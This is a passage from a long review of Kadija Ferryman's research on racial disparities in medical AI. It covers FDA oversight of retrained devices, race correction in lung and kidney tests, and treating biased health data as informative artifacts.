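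Developers can also build a fairness rule into a model, for example by requiring it to detect a disease equally often in rural and urban patients. This works for the groups the developers specify. Chen and colleagues cite research on the formulas that set payments to health insurers. These formulas underpay for people with certain conditions, which gives insurers a reason to avoid them. Adding a fairness rule removed nearly all the underpayment for one such group, with little loss of overall accuracy.

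The fifth stage begins once a hospital uses the model. Chest X-ray models that perform well at one hospital can deteriorate quickly at another, and a model can get worse within a single hospital when the hospital changes its records software. The review's remedies are regular audits of how the model performs for each group and clear documentation of the data behind it. But an audit by race requires data on race, which the national health databases of Canada and France don't record. The paper leaves the question of when, if ever, models should use race to future research.

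The other recommendations are just as general. Chen and colleagues want diverse teams, disclosure of unbalanced datasets and a plan, written before analysis begins, that states the model's purpose. In their most concrete success story, which hardly involves computing, hospitals in California reduced racial disparities in severe bleeding after birth by weighing blood-soaked sponges, so that staff measured every woman's blood loss the same way instead of estimating it by eye.

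### The FDA's plan for software that keeps changing

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many of these models as software as a medical device, meaning software that itself performs a medical function, such as reading a scan. The FDA reviews most such products before they go on sale, and a maker that changes a product significantly usually has to apply again. This works badly for machine learning because developers can improve a model by retraining it on data from new patients every few months. Makers will leave outdated versions in hospitals if every retraining needs a new review, but if no retraining is reviewed, the product in use may soon differ from the one the FDA examined.

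In April 2019 the FDA proposed a solution in a discussion paper. A maker would describe in advance which parts of its software it expected to change, and how it would retrain and test each new version. The FDA would review this plan along with the product. The maker could then make any change covered by the plan without a new application, provided it monitored how the software performed with real patients. It would also have to follow "good machine learning practice", standards not yet written for handling data and testing models.

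Ferryman responds to this proposal in *Addressing health disparities in the Food and Drug Administration's artificial intelligence* (2020), a sole-author paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. She accepts the framework and argues that it should address health disparities in both premarket review, before a product goes on sale, and postmarket review, once it is in use. She also argues that attention to disparities should be part of good machine learning practice. The purpose is to anticipate and reduce "group harms", injuries that fall on one group of patients. Response-ability.tech's *Dr Kadija Ferryman*, a conference listing from the same period, summarizes her criticism that federal guidance fails to address how health data reflect inequities.

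Retraining makes this urgent. For example, the maker of an app that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs might retrain it on images from clinics with mostly light-skinned patients.

| | Melanomas | Found before retraining | Found after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 900 | 720 (80%) | 774 (86%) |
| Darker skin | 100 | 80 (80%) | 60 (60%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 834 (83.4%) |

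If the maker had promised only better overall results in its plan, it could release this version without asking anyone. Ferryman's argument would require the maker, at the premarket stage, to show whose skin the training images came from, report results for each group and commit to rejecting any update that made one group worse off. At the postmarket stage, the maker would report results by group from the clinics, where problems appear that the original test images could not reveal. Unpublished results that Kasia Chmielinski of the Data Nutrition Project presented at the Duke-Margolis workshop make the example plausible. Leading algorithms recognized melanoma 90 percent of the time in images from one clinic and 1.4 percent in images from another. Chmielinski's slide listed the result for melanoma on darker skin only as "we don't know".

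### FDA policy since 2020

Others were pressing the FDA on the same point, so what followed can't be traced to a single paper. The American Medical Association had responded to the 2019 proposal by asking for safeguards, as described in its *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes*. Jercich's *FDA highlights the need to address bias in AI* reported that FDA officials themselves stressed the need for diverse training data at a public meeting in October 2020.

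In its January 2021 action plan, the FDA kept the idea of approving changes in advance and promised research on detecting bias in algorithms. That October, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts released ten principles of good machine learning practice, which include representative datasets and monitoring after deployment, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. One principle lists race and ethnicity among the characteristics a dataset should reflect. But the principles are not binding, and the FDA could encourage makers to submit results by subgroup but could not require them, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Review Can Limit Bias Risks in Medical Devices Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

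Congress gave the advance plans a legal basis in December 2022. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks makers to assess the risks of each planned change, including unintended bias. Its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued a month later, is closer to what Ferryman wanted, because in it the FDA recommends that makers report performance by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity, and plan for monitoring after sale. Both draft and final guidance are recommendations, and makers can propose another way of meeting the law.

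Voluntary disclosure had not achieved much. *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* reports that the news outlet STAT counted 161 AI products approved by the FDA between 2012 and 2020. Public documents gave the amount of patient data used for validation for 73 of them, and the racial makeup of the patients for seven. Of the 692 devices on the FDA's list by late 2023, 3.6 percent had public summaries that reported race or ethnicity. Makers may have given the FDA more information in confidence, but a hospital choosing a product has only what is public.

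Makers may often have had little to report. *Challenges in translational machine learning* cites a review in which 126 of 130 approved devices had been tested only retrospectively, on existing data. The article also cites Ferryman's paper in support of monitoring after approval, so that clinics can report biases that developers missed.

By January 2025 the FDA had authorized almost 1,000 AI-enabled devices, according to *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), and it was turning to generative AI. Generative AI produces text or images, so a product can answer questions that nobody tested it on. In a press release of August 18, the FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on risk assessment, premarket evaluation and postmarket monitoring. By November it had received more than 500 comments, which conflicted,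 as RAPS's *GenAI* reported. In October the agency put AI on its list of guidance to prioritize in fiscal 2027 (Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). As of late 2026, the FDA examines AI at both of the stages Ferryman named, but still only recommends reporting results by race.

### Arguments over stricter rules

Business groups mainly object to cost and delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output would cause. It warns that a poorly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber also expects AI to expand care in underserved communities, so delay could hurt some of the people equity rules are meant to protect.

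Measuring a program's accuracy by race is also statistically difficult. To estimate how often it detects a disease in black patients, a maker needs black patients who have the disease. With 40 of them and a true detection rate of 85 percent, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. If the disease affects 1 percent of people and 13 percent of those tested are black, finding those 40 means testing about 31,000 people. A small company could not afford that for every group. It could often collect stored images from known cases instead, which is much cheaper, or narrow the margin with data gathered after sale. This makes the postmarket half of Ferryman's proposal more practical than a strict premarket requirement.

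Although it favors lighter regulation, the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, argues in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that premarket review cannot catch failures that emerge only in use, and proposes low-cost monitoring. By contrast, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Oregon Health & Science University want a special FDA panel to review all AI software for its effect on disparities, MedTech Dive reported. Their plan would have makers evaluate their datasets, report existing disparities and measure accuracy across groups. It would be thorough, but it would add a new process for every product, including many that pose little risk.

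*Introducing a Fairness Checkpoint for Data Quality and Evidence*, a law article, treats fairness as part of the duty Congress gave the FDA to judge whether devices are safe and effective. A legal objection is that fairness is a separate matter. The article's position is convincing on accuracy, since a melanoma app that misses 40 percent of cancers on darker skin is not effective for those patients, whatever its average accuracy. It is less convincing for harms that arise from how a hospital uses an accurate product.

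The cost algorithm caused harm of this second kind, and stricter device rules would probably not have stopped it. Since 2016, federal law has excluded software for the administrative support of health care facilities from the definition of a medical device, and hospitals have generally used scores for allocating care programs without FDA review. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which *Perspectives on healthcare artificial intelligence policy from health equity professionals* points to, now covers part of this gap by barring discrimination by clinical algorithms. Under a 2024 rule, hospitals and insurers that take federal money must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race and similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. This makes the buyer responsible, but buyers often cannot tell how a product performs for different groups unless the maker has tested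 it. The rule is also less useful against a tool like the cost algorithm, which did not use race as an input.

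## Johns Hopkins: reading biased health data as evidence

Ferryman had joined Johns Hopkins by December 2021 and still works there, at the Berman Institute of Bioethics and the Bloomberg School of Public Health. Her profile at Data & Society lists race correction first among her research subjects, followed by risk scores and disease prediction in genomics, medical records and AI. Race correction means adjusting a clinical measurement or risk score according to the patient's recorded race. At NYU, Ferryman had asked regulators to check how software affects different groups. Her main idea at Johns Hopkins applies to an earlier stage, when developers look at a dataset and decide what to predict from it.

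### Why a representative dataset can mislead

In an essay that the University of Oslo published in February 2022, Ferryman recalls an online talk about a machine learning tool for detecting prostate cancer. The speaker had not mentioned race, so she asked how the developers had considered disparities. The speaker replied that the team had used a representative dataset.

Ferryman did not think this answered the question. Black men in the United States are more likely than white men to get prostate cancer and to die of it. They are also less likely to get a diagnostic MRI and wait longer between diagnosis and treatment. Biology may contribute to the gap, but she cites evidence that black and white men who receive similar care have similar outcomes.

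She and Winn had described this problem with late diagnosis in their 2018 op-ed. Suppose developers collect 1,000 scans of prostate tumors, 130 of them from black men, matching their share of the population. If black men get their scans later in the disease, few of those 130 will show early tumors, and the software may miss early tumors in black men, which doctors could most easily treat.

Ferryman calls health data "political artifacts", meaning that they reflect power in a society and help to shape it. She wants people to stop calling datasets biased, following the researcher Kinjal Dave, who argues that the word directs attention to the intentions of individual technologists and away from the institutions they work for. She recommends adding anthropologists, sociologists and historians to the teams that build medical AI.

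The advice favors Ferryman's own profession, though the prostate example shows what such a person could contribute. The case against the word "bias" is weaker. Obermeyer and his co-authors could reduce the cost algorithm's bias only because they had defined that bias as a quantity. Ferryman used the word again the following year in the title of her best-known article.

### How race correction works

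Some health data include adjustments for race that a developer may not notice. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Race is Not Biology* (2025) dates the wider debate about these adjustments to 2020, when the pandemic and the murder of George Floyd drew attention to racial inequities in medicine. That year the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a critique by Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones, who listed race-adjusted tools in fields from heart surgery to obstetrics.

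Lung function testing is one of the oldest cases. A patient blows into a spirometer, which measures the volume of air, and software compares the result with the volume expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. American laboratories commonly lowered the expected volume by 10 to 15 percent for black patients. The table shows the effect of a 15 percent correction on the result of a man who blows 3.1 liters, if the expected volume for a white man of his age and height is 4.0 liters.

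| | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected volume | 4.0 liters | 3.4 liters |
| Measured volume | 3.1 liters | 3.1 liters |
| Share of expected volume | 77.5% | 91% |
| Result with a cutoff of 80% | Impaired | Normal |

Current guidelines use a statistical lower limit instead of a flat 80 percent, but the correction works the same way. Two men with identical lungs get different results, and the black man may miss out on treatment or disability pay.

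The historian Lundy Braun traced the practice back to slavery. In the 1850s Samuel Cartwright, a southern physician and slaveholder, used spirometer readings to argue that black people had weaker lungs and that forced labor was good for them. Later researchers measured lower average volumes in black Americans, but they rarely accounted for polluted air, poor childhood nutrition or dangerous work. If those conditions explain part of the difference, the correction treats the damage they caused as normal.

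In 2023 a panel of the American Thoracic Society decided that doctors should not consider race when interpreting these tests, as *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports. James Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that race-neutral equations could raise annual disability payments to black veterans by more than $1 billion and lower those to white veterans by $0.5 billion. Some black workers, however, could lose access to jobs that require good lungs, such as firefighting.

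The kidney equation had a similar correction. Laboratories estimate how much blood the kidneys filter per minute from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The equation raised the estimate for black patients by about 16 percent, on the theory that they had more muscle, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*. American patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. A black patient whose uncorrected estimate was 18 would have received a result of 20.9 and would have had to get sicker to qualify. Nwamaka Eneanya, Peter Reese and colleagues found that removing the correction could move about a third of black patients into a more severe category of kidney disease, as Penn LDI's *ending the legacy of racism in clinical tests* reports.

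In 2021, a research collaboration published a new equation for estimating kidney function without race. Compared with direct measurements, the old equation overestimated kidney function in black patients by a median of 3.7 units, and the new one underestimated it by 3.6. An underestimate gets a patient to a specialist sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between the groups.

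American transplant rules now require race-neutral estimates, and in 2023 hospitals began recalculating the waiting time of black patients whom the old equation had delayed. By March 2024, more than 14,000 had received credit for extra waiting time. Many other equations still include race. In June 2026, the Council of Medical Specialty Societies announced a $2.6 million initiative on methods for deciding when race belongs in a clinical equation (CMSS 2026).

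### Invisible and hypervisible patients

Race correction gives too much weight to a patient's race, while the studies behind many guidelines included very few black patients. Ferryman connected these problems in *Bounded Justice, Inclusion, and the Hyper/Invisibility of Race in Precision Medicine* (2023), a lead article in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. She argues that medical research makes black people both invisible and hypervisible, and that each condition reinforces the other.

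The heart-variant case from her 2018 talk can illustrate how race becomes invisible, because the researchers had included hardly any black people as controls. A project that responds by recruiting heavily by race may make race hypervisible if its researchers then attribute every difference they find to ancestry.

Ferryman takes the idea of "bounded justice" from the public health scholar Melissa Creary, who argues that a program meant to be fair has limited effect when earlier injustice has left people without some of what they need to benefit from it. For example, a study can enroll black volunteers and return their genetic results, but a volunteer without insurance may have no doctor to take the results to. Ferryman suggests that researchers ask at each stage of a project whom they are making invisible or hypervisible.

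In their commentary *Reconfiguring Health*, Sturm and Zoldan apply her approach to mental health care for migrants and other minorities. It carries over easily, which suggests that the question is useful but also very general. A researcher can't use the question to tell how much attention to race is too much.

### Data as artifact

Ferryman's most influential work from this period is more practical. In *Considering Biased Data as Informative Artifacts in AI-Assisted Health Care*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on August 31, 2023, Ferryman, Maxine Mackintosh and Marzyeh Ghassemi propose reading biased or missing health data as evidence of the practices and institutions that produced them. Mackintosh worked at Genomics England and the Alan Turing Institute. Ghassemi, a computer scientist now at MIT, had written the 2020 review of ethical machine learning with Ferryman.

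Archaeologists keep broken pots because they can show how people cooked and traded. According to Ouyang (2023), in *How an archaeological approach can help leverage biased data in AI*, the three authors want developers to treat clinical data similarly. They reject the saying "garbage in, garbage out", which Ferryman had used to open her 2018 op-ed.

The article sets two ways of dealing with flawed data side by side. These are the main steps, as AuntMinnie's *SIIM* summarizes them:

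| Problem | Technical remedy | Artifact approach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements already corrected for race | Adjust the model for differences in performance between groups, or collect more data on those groups | Have an interdisciplinary group ask why the correction exists, whether it has changed and how clinicians use it, then revise the problem or the model's assumptions |
| Missing data | Impute the missing values, drop groups likely to have gaps, or find other sources | Have the group ask why the data are missing, look for undertreatment and exclusion, and teach people about barriers to care, then build new tools if needed |

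The lung example shows why the technical remedy can fail in the first case. A developer might train software to recognize impaired lungs on chest scans, using past spirometer results as the correct answers. Although both men blew 3.1 liters, the training data would label the white man impaired and the black man normal. Even if the developer adjusts the model until it agrees with those answers equally often for both races, it will still classify the black man's lungs as normal.

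Deleting race from the data would not solve this either. Judy Gichoya, Ghassemi and colleagues showed in 2022 that AI can identify a patient's race from an X-ray even when radiologists cannot, so the model could still learn the correction. Someone who knew how spirometry software worked would tell the developer to use the original volumes in liters. Once the developer knows the history, the fix is technical and fairly easy, provided the hospital kept the original measurements.

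Missing data are harder. Imputation fills a gap with an estimate from similar patients, and it works well if the patients with gaps are similar to those without. Suppose a hospital measured blood sugar in only 50 of 100 patients who spoke little English, because staff tested them only when they looked very ill. If a developer fills in the other 50 from those results, the 100 patients will seem sicker overall than they are. An interdisciplinary group might find that the ward had too few interpreters. The hospital could then hire more, which would help patients whether or not anyone built the software.

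The cost algorithm is a different kind of case because its data accurately showed lower spending on black patients. "AI is really good at recognizing patterns", Ferryman said of the case in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Dispelling Disparities* (2023), and problems start when people lack the context for a pattern. More data of the same kind would only have confirmed the pattern of lower spending. The developers needed to ask what spending measures. Under the artifact approach, developers ask this kind of question before they choose an outcome.

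Ferryman later explained that she and her co-authors don't tell developers to stop imputing data or building better datasets, only to stop throwing away existing data as garbage. They also have no fixed rule on race. Ghassemi told Ouyang that there is "no single right solution" to whether a risk score should include self-reported race. In other work, she, Vinith Suriyakumar and Berk Ustun found that adding such information can make predictions worse for minority patients.

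In a letter to the journal that November, *Informative Artifacts in AI-Assisted Care*, Azizi, Vedelli and Anand (2023) warned that AI trained on records without data on race and ethnicity is inherently biased. They expected the worst results where the bias runs in the same direction as existing injustice. Their warning is compatible with the article, since people can study a flawed dataset without deploying a tool trained on it. But the article's approach has a limit, because experts cannot compare how a hospital treated black and white patients if the hospital never recorded their race. They would first have to collect more data, which is one of the technical remedies.

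### Using a model's mistakes as a clue

Ferryman also suggests learning from the models themselves. In Discover's *How Bias Can Creep into Health Care Algorithms and Data*, she pointed to a 2020 study in which researchers used AI to examine health data. She argued that if a model is less accurate for women or for people with public insurance, the gap may be a sign of unequal care, and the AI is then "almost sort of the starting point" of an investigation.

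Lower accuracy has other possible causes. The kidney injury model in the 2020 review performed worse for women, but its training data included few women, which alone can lower accuracy. A hospital would have to rule this out, for instance by training the model on equal numbers of men and women, before concluding anything about care.

Research on knee pain shows how well the method can work. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays doctors grade as equally bad. In 2021, Emma Pierson, who also co-wrote the 2020 review, and her colleagues trained a model to predict from X-rays how much pain patients reported, rather than what grade a doctor would give. The standard grades, from a system two British doctors published in 1957, accounted for 9 percent of the racial gap in pain, while the model's scores accounted for 43 percent. The X-rays contained signs of painful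 damage that the grades left out, so less of the gap may come from outside the knee than the grades suggested. Doctors use the grades to help decide who gets a knee replacement, so the finding could affect treatment.

### The Data Artifacts Glossary

Gameiro, Woite and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to put the 2023 article into practice. In *The Data Artifacts Glossary*, they credit Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi with the approach and propose a shared public catalog of the known artifacts in each health dataset. Anyone can suggest an entry through the software-sharing site GitHub, and volunteer maintainers review it.

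They began with MIMIC-IV, a widely used database of more than 70,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. According to one entry, pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, missed low oxygen more often in the database's black and Hispanic patients, possibly because manufacturers had calibrated them mostly on people with lighter skin. According to another, staff measured blood sugar more often in patients who were male, black, Hispanic or proficient in English, so developers can't assume that minority patients always got less attention.

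The glossary suggests that a developer who needs reliable oxygen levels could use arterial blood tests instead of faulty finger-clip readings. This is useful advice, but doctors order arterial tests mainly for patients they are already worried about, so results would be missing for many of the healthier patients.

A catalog like this solves part of the cost problem. Ferryman and her co-authors ask for expert time early in a project, when a small company may have neither a historian nor the budget for one. If researchers investigate a dataset once and publish what they find, every later team can use the results. But a short entry leaves out much of what an anthropologist would want to know. The glossary's explanations for the oximeter and blood sugar patterns are hypotheses, and confirming the blood sugar explanation would mean talking to the staff who did the testing. Gameiro and colleagues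 also acknowledge that the project depends on steady contributions from volunteers.

There is no clear example of a hospital or manufacturer changing a tool in use because of the 2023 article. The best precedent is the kidney equation, which researchers replaced two years before the article appeared. Critics had traced the equation's race correction to weak evidence about muscle mass. This history gave doctors a reason to distrust the old equation, but researchers needed data from thousands of patients with directly measured kidney function to build a new one. The artifact approach will probably work the same way elsewhere, by helping developers identify which numbers to check.

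### Equity by design and generative AI

In June 2024 Ferryman gave a keynote to the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, whose members manage the software behind medical scans. Imaging accounts for more FDA-cleared AI products than any other field, so these specialists are often the first to see how such products behave in a hospital. She endorsed a federal call for "health equity by design", which means considering disparities while planning a system. She said audits of finished products are important, but people should not rely on them alone.

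Ferryman also pointed out that good principles can conflict. The FAIR principles ask researchers to make data easy to find and reuse, while the CARE principles, which Indigenous communities developed, give those communities authority over data about them. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona, for example, gave blood for diabetes research and objected when they learned that scientists had reused it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. In such a case, a designer has to choose between the two sets of principles, and an audit of the finished software would come too late to help.

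Ferryman was also among the 51 people who wrote *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), a report from a summit on AI organized by the medical journal *JAMA*. It covers generative AI as well as older tools, and finds that many widely used products get little evaluation of their health effects, partly because the FDA does not oversee them. Hospitals use AI to schedule operations and to request insurers' approval for treatment, and insurers use it to judge those requests. Many American doctors believe the insurers' tools are harming patients, but the report found no studies of whether the tools had changed how often insurers refuse requests.

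AI scribes, a fast-growing product, listen to patients' appointments and write the notes and the bill. Angus and colleagues expect that an AI agent may soon accompany every conversation between doctors and patients in the United States. In the records Ferryman studies, clinicians have long fitted their notes to the billing software's options, and now a program will also select which of a patient's words to keep. If a scribe leaves out more of what patients with certain accents say, developers who later use the records will find thinner notes for those patients and may not know why.

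The summit report calls for evaluating tools in the hospitals that use them, and for a nationally representative data system that would show whether results carry over from one place to another. It notes that most existing standards check safety or compliance, not whether patients get better. It also explains that hospitals seldom do more because insurers don't pay for most AI tools, and hospitals already have to cover staff training, maintenance and monitoring. A careful study of a dataset's history would add to these unreimbursed costs.

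Ferryman's public comments on the dangers of AI are about unequal care, and she does not appear to have taken a position on wider risks from advanced AI. She told Johns Hopkins Medicine she hoped AI would reduce some disparities and feared it would otherwise be "just another tool that's part of the same pattern".
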